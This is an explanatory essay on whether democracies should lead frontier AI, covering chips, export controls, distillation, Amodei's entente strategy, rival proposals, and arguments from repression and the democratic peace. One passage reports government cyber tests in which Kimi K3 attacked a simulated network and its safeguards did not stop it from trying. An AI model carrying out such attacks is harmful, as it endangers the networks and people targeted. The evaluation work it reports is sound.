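# Should a coalition of democracies lead frontier AI?

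## What must a newcomer know about frontier AI and who builds it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of American companies build the strongest systems, and a larger group of Chinese companies is some months behind. These systems can find and exploit software flaws, speed up research and be used by armies, so governments have come to treat a lead in frontier AI as a form of national power.

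Several AI company leaders and security scholars think democracies should lead the development of frontier AI. The best-known version of this view is the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The view raises the questions of who may lead, what test should decide that, and, if the test is democracy, on what terms everyone else must live with the result.

### Why frontier models need so much compute

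A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. Software gives the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next token, a fragment somewhat shorter than a word on average. The software then compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and for behaving as its developers intend.

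A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For example, a model that uses one trillion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 500 trillion operations a second would take about 7,600 years to finish, while 50,000 of them would take about eight weeks. "Compute" here means those chips and the data centres that house them.

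Running the finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token, less than training does, but the computation continues for as long as the model is in use. If the illustrative model produced a billion answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, it would use as much computation in 60 days as its whole training run did. A country with enough chips to train a frontier model could still lack enough to use it across its economy or its armed forces.

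Developers also need compute for research, because they find better training methods by running experiments on the same chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that an advantage in compute therefore grows, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods, which get more out of every chip. It adds that models increasingly help to build their successors, which would strengthen this effect. Anthropic sells frontier models and campaigns for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so its policy judgements need outside support. Brookings, a Washington research institute, supports the basic claim that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are short of compute, and blames limited capital as well as American restrictions.

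The expense helps to explain why so few American companies compete at the top. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms build competitive models, and many began as something else. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026. Gul sees this spread as a strength, since the failure of one or two companies would not remove China from the competition.

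### The chip supply chain

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American firms design most of them, chiefly Nvidia but also Google and Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC then manufactures the chips, building billions of transistors onto silicon wafers. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it, or it sits idle until data arrives. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies supply many of the wafers, specialty chemicals and precision tools that chip factories use.

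Each of these steps took decades to master, and money alone has not let latecomers skip them. China's government, for example, began investing heavily in semiconductors years before the United States restricted AI chips, yet Anthropic notes that Chinese manufacturers still lack extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic also cites an analysis of the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in which the total processing performance of Huawei's output is projected to be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

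The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, especially Taiwan's factories. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports research that found China more exposed than the US to supply chain disruptions. This difference gives the US and its partners something to withhold from China.

### What export controls do

Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Officials may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict chipmaking equipment. Without their controls, the policy would be much less effective, because American firms do not make every machine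 a chip factory needs.

The limits on equipment matter because they stop China from simply replacing the chips it cannot buy. Chinese developers can turn to domestic suppliers, but "they can't get the volume", Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge told Egypt Independent. The rules on which chips China can buy also change. President Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's newest, but by mid-2026 Beijing had yet to clear the imports.

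Chinese companies have found two main ways around the rules: smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Stewart points to trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illicitly through Malaysia, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies could also rent time on advanced chips in data centres in places such as Southeast Asia. This was legal for a long time because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

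In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved against such rentals. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres now need a licence for advanced chips that they use to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying customers under American ownership. The US government cited the risk of diversion as its reason for adding these five countries, including Brazil, which holds competitive elections.

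The controls probably slow Chinese developers and raise their costs without shutting them out. China's developers have stayed close to the frontier in spite of the controls, and Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. That shows Chinese chips can train such a model, but China may not have enough of them to train and serve many at once, since Huawei's production figures suggest a severe shortage.

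### Distillation and open weights

Chips are one route to a strong model, and distillation is another. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, then trains the weaker model on the questions and answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the original expense, because the answers draw on work that the first developer already paid for.

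Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and calls this industrial espionage. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and treats the American charges as politics. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since someone using a standard technique can still break a contract in how they get the data. The law is unsettled enough that Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal.

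The practice is almost certainly widespread. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, links the motive to the chip shortage, because developers with too little compute look for ways to make up the difference.

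Open-weight models pose a different problem for controlling who has frontier AI. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and let customers use a model only through the company's own service, so the company can refuse dangerous requests or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. This gives researchers and small companies a powerful tool at low cost, but it also lets users remove the developer's safeguards.

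Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model in the world at that time. The practice may be weakening, though, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have started to keep their strongest models to themselves.

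### How far ahead the United States is

The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks very different depending on whether it is measured in performance or time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7% in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. Other researchers measure how many months ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now.

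Epoch AI has the longest record of the second kind. On its index, which combines many tests into one score, every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. The newest estimate in months from a public body came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. According to NDTV, it found leading Chinese models level with frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

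Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on the same index, which Epoch AI equates to four months. The same gap is about 5% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which is a little over 152 points. But eight points is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which nobody would call equivalent. The estimates in months are therefore a better guide to what a lead is worth than percentages, which mean little on such scales.

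Direct tests on hard tasks support the same conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

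That last result is why a narrowing gap worries people who have no stake in national rivalry. The British institute warned that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards, a warning discussed in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws.

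The United States leads by roughly four to eight months, according to estimates made in 2026. That range is uncertain. The British figure covers only one field and only open-weight models, so it may miss stronger closed Chinese systems. Tests of released models also miss any that American companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public.

The lead may have begun to widen again since the summer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies, who said that better defences against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that the November rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. These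 are anonymous accounts of plans, and shortages also push developers to use compute more efficiently. That same week Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with a new design that the company says matches systems around three or four times its size. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be longer than the average Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

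## How is a coalition of democracies supposed to win and use an AI lead?

To gain power over other states from an AI lead of a few months, a country's government and companies must make the lead last and turn it into something those states want or fear before rivals catch up. Amodei has published three versions of his entente strategy since 2024, and they differ on what the lead is for and what a country must do to share in it.

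### The 2024 plan, step by step

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, deals mostly with what AI could do for health, science and poor countries, and gives the entente strategy only a few paragraphs. Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would inherently favour democracy, because it makes propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

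The coalition would proceed as follows:

1. It secures its own supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which means training larger models on more compute as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. It uses the resulting AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It shares what powerful AI makes possible with a steadily growing circle of states, which in return back its efforts to spread democracy. Amodei calls this the carrot and compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
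6. The remaining adversaries become so isolated that they do better by taking the same bargain. They stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

Amodei gives no formula for that last step, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose a rival government would gain V by catching up, has probability p of succeeding, and would lose C by continuing to compete. If the coalition's offer is worth B, the rival is better off accepting when B > pV − C. With V at 100, C at 10 and a 50% chance of success, competing is worth 40, so an offer worth 20 fails. If chip controls cut the chance of success to 20%, competing is worth only 10, and the same offer succeeds. Military superiority and isolation raise C, and a more generous offer raises B.

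The offer loses its value, though, if the rival doubts that the coalition will keep its word. An autocrat who expects the bargain to drive him from office may also consider it worse than no deal. The 2024 terms make that fear reasonable, because a ruler who depends on censorship would be giving up far more than a place in the AI competition. Amodei wanted partners to help promote democracy, and he hoped that democracies would use their better AI to win an "information war" by providing information and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor. He imagined dissidents everywhere carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

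The benefits offered to countries that support the coalition could be very large. Amodei's "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which would make an economy about six times larger in a decade. But he also describes health and prosperity for the poorest countries as something the world owes to every human being, while the entente makes at least some benefits conditional on political support. He does not say which benefits a country would lose by staying outside.

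If everything worked, the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough if democracies could turn it into a durable one, but he was vague about how they would do that. In a footnote, he wrote that he expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine.

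The essay leaves most practical matters open, including which countries would be members, how large the lead should be and what body would decide who has earned the benefits. Amodei presents the strategy as his current guess and adds that it would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, as well as "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance of carrot and stick. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark interprets "scaling quickly" as racing to build human-level AI and calls the plan a suicide race.

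Amodei credited the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute known for its work on defence, and said the paper laid out roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. Not all RAND researchers favour this approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to human-level AI, however the technology develops. They say explicitly that this is not a strategy for winning the race.

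### January 2026: a buffer for safety, and limits on democracies

Amodei returned to the plan in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel to his earlier essay. Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of other non-democracies with large data centres and AI companies like his own.

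In 2024, Amodei treated withholding chips as one step among several, but he now calls it "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He would sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so the controls would matter most during that time. He would keep them even if powerful AI took much longer to arrive.

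The biggest change is in what the lead is for. In 2024, the plan was for democracies to scale quickly and use the result to gain military and political advantage. In the January essay, Amodei adds that a lead gives them a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. With an 18-month lead, for example, they could spend an extra six months on safety work and still be a year ahead. Today's lead is roughly four to eight months, so the same delay could use up all of it.

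A buffer against China does not reduce competition between American companies. If OpenAI pauses for six months while Google does not, OpenAI loses customers regardless of China's progress. Amodei recognises this, and wants a common legal framework to govern the race among companies inside democracies. The buffer therefore depends on domestic regulation as much as on export controls, and he concedes that US policymakers have largely rejected both.

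Amodei also explains much more fully than in the 2024 footnote how a temporary lead could become durable. By January 2026 AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic, and he thought one generation of models might be building the next by itself within one or two years. Whoever reached that point first could pull further ahead. This makes the argument for leading much more urgent, but also more dependent on a forecast.

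The January essay is blunter than its predecessor about military matters. Amodei argues that a coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. But he also proposes limits that the 2024 essay lacked. He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He entirely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but with safeguards, because he fears that a handful of people could otherwise command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Once democracies accepted these limits, they could press for an international taboo, with the worst uses of AI treated as crimes against humanity.

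The offer of benefits to other countries has almost disappeared from Amodei's proposals. He lists five defences against the use of AI to seize power, and none of them is such an offer.

### June 2026: a coalition with entry standards

The offer returned five months later. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, devotes a section to "leadership by democracies" and gives the coalition something close to a programme. It has six operating goals:

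- *Managing the supply chain.* Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.
- *Coordinating on risk.* Members adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence services track misuse together.
- *Sharing benefits.* Members use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's gains, for example by aligning their rules for approving medicines, and help those gains to reach developing countries.
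- *Mutual defence.* Members defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI. They make sure that together they produce enough cyberdefences, drones and classified compute, and they share intelligence.
- *Rejecting AI-powered repression.* Members renounce it and adopt safeguards against it.
- *Macroeconomic cooperation.* Members coordinate economic support if AI destroys jobs, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

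Much of this would extend Amodei's proposed US rules to other countries. Those rules would require powerful models to be tested by qualified outsiders and let the government block any model that poses unacceptable risks. The six goals do not include the 2024 instruction to scale quickly.

The entry rule has also changed. In 2024 a country earned benefits by supporting the promotion of democracy, but now it earns them by meeting the coalition's standards, which a government might do without giving up power. The coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit less naturally aligned countries that are willing to meet those standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. Amodei still thinks it important that the most powerful nations be democracies, but he adds "or at least that strong protections exist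 against AI-driven repression."

The number of non-democracies that could join depends on how strictly the coalition applies its standards. Members need safeguards similar to those that Amodei proposes for the United States. These include having courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, banning the weapons' domestic use, and giving anyone who faces government action access to AI as capable as the government's. A monarchy or one-party state could agree to these safeguards, but a court can shut down a ruler's drones only if it is independent of the ruler, and few non-democracies have such courts. The standards would therefore exclude most of the states that a democracy test excludes, unless the coalition applied them loosely, which would let repressive governments obtain advanced chips.

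Amodei does not say who would judge compliance, or what would happen if a member, perhaps a founding one, stopped complying. In his previous essay, in January, he urged caution about placing very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because their governments could seize them. But in June he proposed that members share chips freely, and some members might be such countries.

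Amodei's language is softer than in his 2024 essay, with "mutual defence" in place of military superiority, but his aims are only slightly less ambitious. He still wants it to be clear what countries lose by staying outside the coalition, and he wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

### Other versions of the plan

Several related plans came out before Amodei's first essay. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) was published three months earlier and uses the same nuclear comparison. Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also act together to keep high-risk systems away from outsiders, mainly by controlling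 chips and cloud computing. The shared benefits give countries a reason to accept regulation, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with laxer rules.

O'Keefe explains in more detail than Amodei how such a bargain would work. An intergovernmental body would write safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, much as they do for nuclear safety and money laundering. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

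The benefits could be cheap access to models, computing capacity for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to lead in deciding which. He also sees a danger that a country could take shared chips or model weights and then leave, which applies directly to Amodei's plan to share chips. Access to a model hosted abroad avoids this danger because the host can end it, but it leaves the receiving country dependent on the host. O'Keefe says the whole scheme may depend on solving this problem, and he does not claim to have solved it.

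Chips for Peace would be open to most states that accept its terms. O'Keefe expects America and its democratic allies to form the core because they control the chip supply chain, contributing more than 90% of its value. He leaves open whether to admit only democracies, since countries face the dangers of AI whatever their political system. He also acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and their governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds AI for its own armed forces would be harder to hold to the rules.

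*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, published by the Hoover Institution in December 2024, focuses more on surviving an attack than on striking a bargain. Its authors are Philip Zelikow of Hoover, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. They ask what would happen if hostile states or the "worst people in the world" had the most advanced models. They want the United States and its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, but most of the work they describe is defensive. Governments would assess the gravest threats, including loss of control over an AI system, then develop countermeasures and prepare society for threats that get past them. Some of this work requires frontier models, just as vaccine researchers need access to dangerous pathogens.

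According to the Hoover Institution's summary of *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, the plan has three circles of cooperation: the core participants in coalition defence, AI producers, and the wider community worried about the risks. Zelikow and his co-authors say the core must be "ready, willing, and able". That is partly a test of capacity, so a small democracy with no AI industry and modest intelligence services might fail it.

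Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of the year 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, all the frontier laboratories are in the United States, and much of the world economy runs on American AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer markets. Anthropic thinks China could gain the advantage even with somewhat weaker models if its economy and security services adopted them faster.

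To reach the first version, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. It expects a lead to reinforce itself, because a stronger America attracts more partners, and a larger coalition widens the market for American AI and has more say over global norms. Washington could also use its advantage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI safety and trade. But other countries take part mainly as suppliers and customers. Anthropic asks for export promotion in the paper without promising free or subsidised access, a much more commercial offer than the one Amodei made in 2024. His June essay, published only a month after the paper, describes a coalition of sovereign states with mutual obligations.

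The remaining three plans differ mainly in who would build the systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A close alliance of democracies would take part. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would receive the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with it. In exchange, they would give up trying to build superintelligence themselves and accept safety rules.

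Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 op-ed in the *Washington Post* for an American-led coalition with private companies at its centre. He called for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new international institutions that include poorer countries. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that several secure, non-profit laboratories in different democracies study AI safety and prepare defences against dangerous AI. He argued that oversight by several countries would make it harder for any one government or company to abuse the work, and would reduce the risk of an arms race.

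| Proposal | Who leads | What others receive | What they give in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Non-profit laboratories in several democracies | Safety research and defences against dangerous AI | No political bargain; participating states share oversight |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US government project with close democratic allies | Peaceful uses of AI and a promise of no attack | No superintelligence projects of their own; safety rules |
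| O'Keefe, July 2024 | The US and democratic allies, within a wider membership | Model access, computing capacity, technical help or cash | Domestic safety regulation and controls on outsiders |
| Altman, July 2024 | The US, its companies and like-minded states | Access to AI and a part in new institutions | Alignment with the American-led coalition |
| Amodei, October 2024 | A coalition of democracies | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Support for promoting democracy; rivals stop competing |
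| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | The US and partners able to contribute | Joint threat assessment and defence | Work on coalition defence; duties for AI producers |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | American companies, with allied suppliers | American AI products and infrastructure | A preference for American over Chinese AI |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Chips, defence, economic benefits | Export controls, safety rules and no AI-powered repression |

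The eight proposals come from a fairly small circle of people, so they are not eight independent judgements and may look like broader expert agreement than they are. Altman, Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe have worked at OpenAI, as did Amodei before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thanks Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his June essay. The plans still deserve attention on their merits.

### Three different claims about leadership

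People arguing about these plans tend to mix up three claims. The most modest is that democracies should not fall behind in AI. A more ambitious one is that they should hold a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals could not resist them militarily or economically. The most ambitious is that only democracies should develop frontier AI.

All these authors accept that democracies should not fall behind. Zelikow and his co-authors do not go much further. They want an edge, but their measures would be useful even if it were small, and they take no position on when human-level AI will arrive. The laboratories Bengio proposes have a similar defensive purpose. Altman wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, but he does not say that rivals must be unable to resist them. O'Keefe mostly takes the existing lead for granted and asks how to use it while it lasts.

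Amodei and Aschenbrenner want democracies to have a decisive lead. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that an even balance of power would not be enough. It might protect democracies from conquest, but it would leave people in autocracies exposed to AI-powered repression by their own governments. It might also be unstable, because if AI can build better AI, a small advantage could quickly become a large one. And he doubts that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker with much better AI.

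Neither of Amodei's main reasons is conclusive. A coalition with far stronger armed forces could prevent an autocracy from invading its neighbours, but the autocracy could keep watching its citizens with the models it already has. To stop that, the coalition would have to deny it AI almost entirely, or coerce it. The worry about instability depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and Amodei's view on that changed considerably between 2024 and 2026. If progress depends mainly on chips and slow experiments, a rough balance could last for years.

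It is unclear whether the "commanding" lead Anthropic asks for would be decisive. In the June essay, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, but Anthropic hopes for a lead of only 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest in which China reaches each level of ability later.

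Aschenbrenner comes closest to the view that only democracies should develop frontier AI, since everyone outside his alliance would have to give up building superintelligence. If Amodei's 2024 plan worked, the result would be nearly the same, because the last rivals would agree to stop competing. O'Keefe would keep high-risk systems from outsiders but would not require members to be democracies. By June 2026, Amodei had moved towards O'Keefe's position, in that a non-democracy could in principle meet the standards and receive the same chips as everyone else.

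Each claim therefore needs its own defence. The Chinese government's use of AI against Uyghurs, for example, is a good reason for democracies not to let it take the lead. Whether they also need enough power to dictate terms to Beijing depends on what that power would achieve and what a rival would do to stop them from gaining it. The same evidence gives them hardly any reason to stop a country like Singapore from training its own frontier model.

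## Why should a state's form of government decide whether it may lead?

Democracies-first proposals would give democracies the leading role in AI because of their regime type, meaning how they choose their rulers and what limits those rulers, rather than their wealth, technical skill or conduct abroad. The four arguments for using this criterion concern repression, war, accountability and safety, and someone could accept one of them while rejecting the other three.

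### Repression without human enforcers

A dictator cannot repress a country alone. He needs police to make arrests, soldiers to face crowds and clerks to read other people's mail, and sometimes they refuse. In Belgrade in October 2000, most of the police and special forces stood aside when crowds forced Milošević from power. Amodei and Anthropic both think that this dependence limits how bad an autocracy can get and that AI could remove that limit.

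Amodei describes how that might happen. A powerful model could read most of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI companion that had known someone for years could gradually change their opinions. Swarms of armed drones could follow citizens without any officer having to agree to it. Ordinary people would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with, so a regime with these tools might last indefinitely.

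Some of this has begun in China. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. That shows the Chinese government wants such tools, but not how well they work. To measure their effect, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of unrest in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below the province, with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI in each quarter since the early 2010s.

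Police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather helped cause. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Some weather makes protest more likely, and the researchers compared how much it increased unrest in different prefectures. Where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. AI bought by other local agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result comes from policing rather than just from modern,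 well-run local government.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software replaced some of the officers who would have had to face a crowd, though people still had to study its output and make the arrests.

Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Stifling invention may therefore not be enough to make autocracies fall behind in AI. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

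The same evidence is another reason to doubt that a lead would protect people in autocracies from their own governments. Chinese police did all this with facial recognition from the 2010s, without a frontier model. A lead of some months would delay more powerful tools by about as long.

Amodei wants limits on democracies too, because they could misuse the same tools. But automating the police is more dangerous in a one-party state, where the reluctance of ordinary officers may be the last check on the government, than in a democracy, where it is one of several.

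### Democracies and war

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that republics would be slow to start wars because the citizens who pay for them would have to consent. In 1983 the American political scientist Michael Doyle compared lists of liberal states and wars going back to the early nineteenth century and found that secure liberal states had not gone to war with one another. The political scientist Bruce Russett, working partly with Zeev Maoz, tested the idea statistically in *Grasping the Democratic Peace* (1993). They examined pairs of states year by year from 1946 to 1986 and found that two democracies were much less likely than other pairs to fight or even threaten force. The result held after controlling for wealth, alliances and shared borders.

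Russett considered two explanations for why democracies rarely fight each other. The first is that they bring their habit of settling disputes by compromise to their dealings with states they expect to do the same. The second is that their leaders must persuade legislatures and voters before fighting, which takes time and gives the other side warning. He found somewhat more support for the first.

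Both explanations apply only when both states are democracies. A democracy facing an autocracy has less reason to expect compromise, and may fear a surprise attack if it waits for its own legislature. Doyle stressed that liberal states have fought non-liberal ones many times, sometimes with a crusading zeal that made the wars worse. The finding concerns only pairs of democracies, so it does not show that democracies are peaceful towards other states.

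Some sceptics doubt even the narrower claim. Wars are rare and democracies used to be, so chance alone could explain why democracies have fought few wars with each other. In a world of 50 states with ten democracies, only 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or under 4%, consist of two democracies. After 1945, many democracies were also allied against the Soviet Union, which gave them another reason not to fight each other. Russett's controls deal with part of this problem, and democracies have largely stayed at peace with one another since the Soviet collapse. Most scholars accept the pattern but disagree about its cause.

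The most important pair of countries for AI is the United States and China, and only one of them is a democracy. Democratic peace research gives China no reason to think that a coalition with far better AI would leave it alone. It does suggest that coalition members would be unlikely to turn their AI on each other, which matters if several of them are to share chips and models. It might also support the part of Amodei's 2024 plan that would spread democracy, since each new democracy adds more peaceful pairs. However, the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have argued that countries with weak institutions become more warlike while they are democratising.

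*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, rejects the idea that a state's form of government shows how dangerous it is to other countries. Autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, it argues, and foreigners should ask whether a state is aggressive. It compares records of aggression and finds America's far worse, citing the Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after 2001 and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president.

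The magazine is right that repression at home differs from aggression abroad, but its comparison is one-sided. It leaves out China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 and its military pressure on Taiwan. China also lacked the means to fight far from its borders for most of that period, so its restraint may be weak evidence of how it would behave with the world's best AI. But this should not reassure anyone about the coalition, because the American record is the best evidence available of how a democracy behaves when it is much stronger than its opponents, and a decisive lead would put the coalition in that position.

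### Whom elections and courts protect

Any state with a large lead in AI will make mistakes and will probably abuse its lead at some point. The argument from accountability is that a democracy can correct these mistakes and abuses. Reporters can expose them, courts can order the government to stop, and voters can remove the people responsible. In a one-party state, the ruling party controls the newspapers and the judges, so a mistake or abuse may continue until the party chooses to end it.

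This argument is strong for someone who lives in the leading democracy. But most people affected by its AI would live elsewhere, with no vote in its elections and weaker rights in its courts. In 1990, the US Supreme Court decided that the constitutional limits on searches did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. A 2008 law let American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. If an American AI system read everyone's messages, US law would protect people in Ohio much more than people in Kenya.

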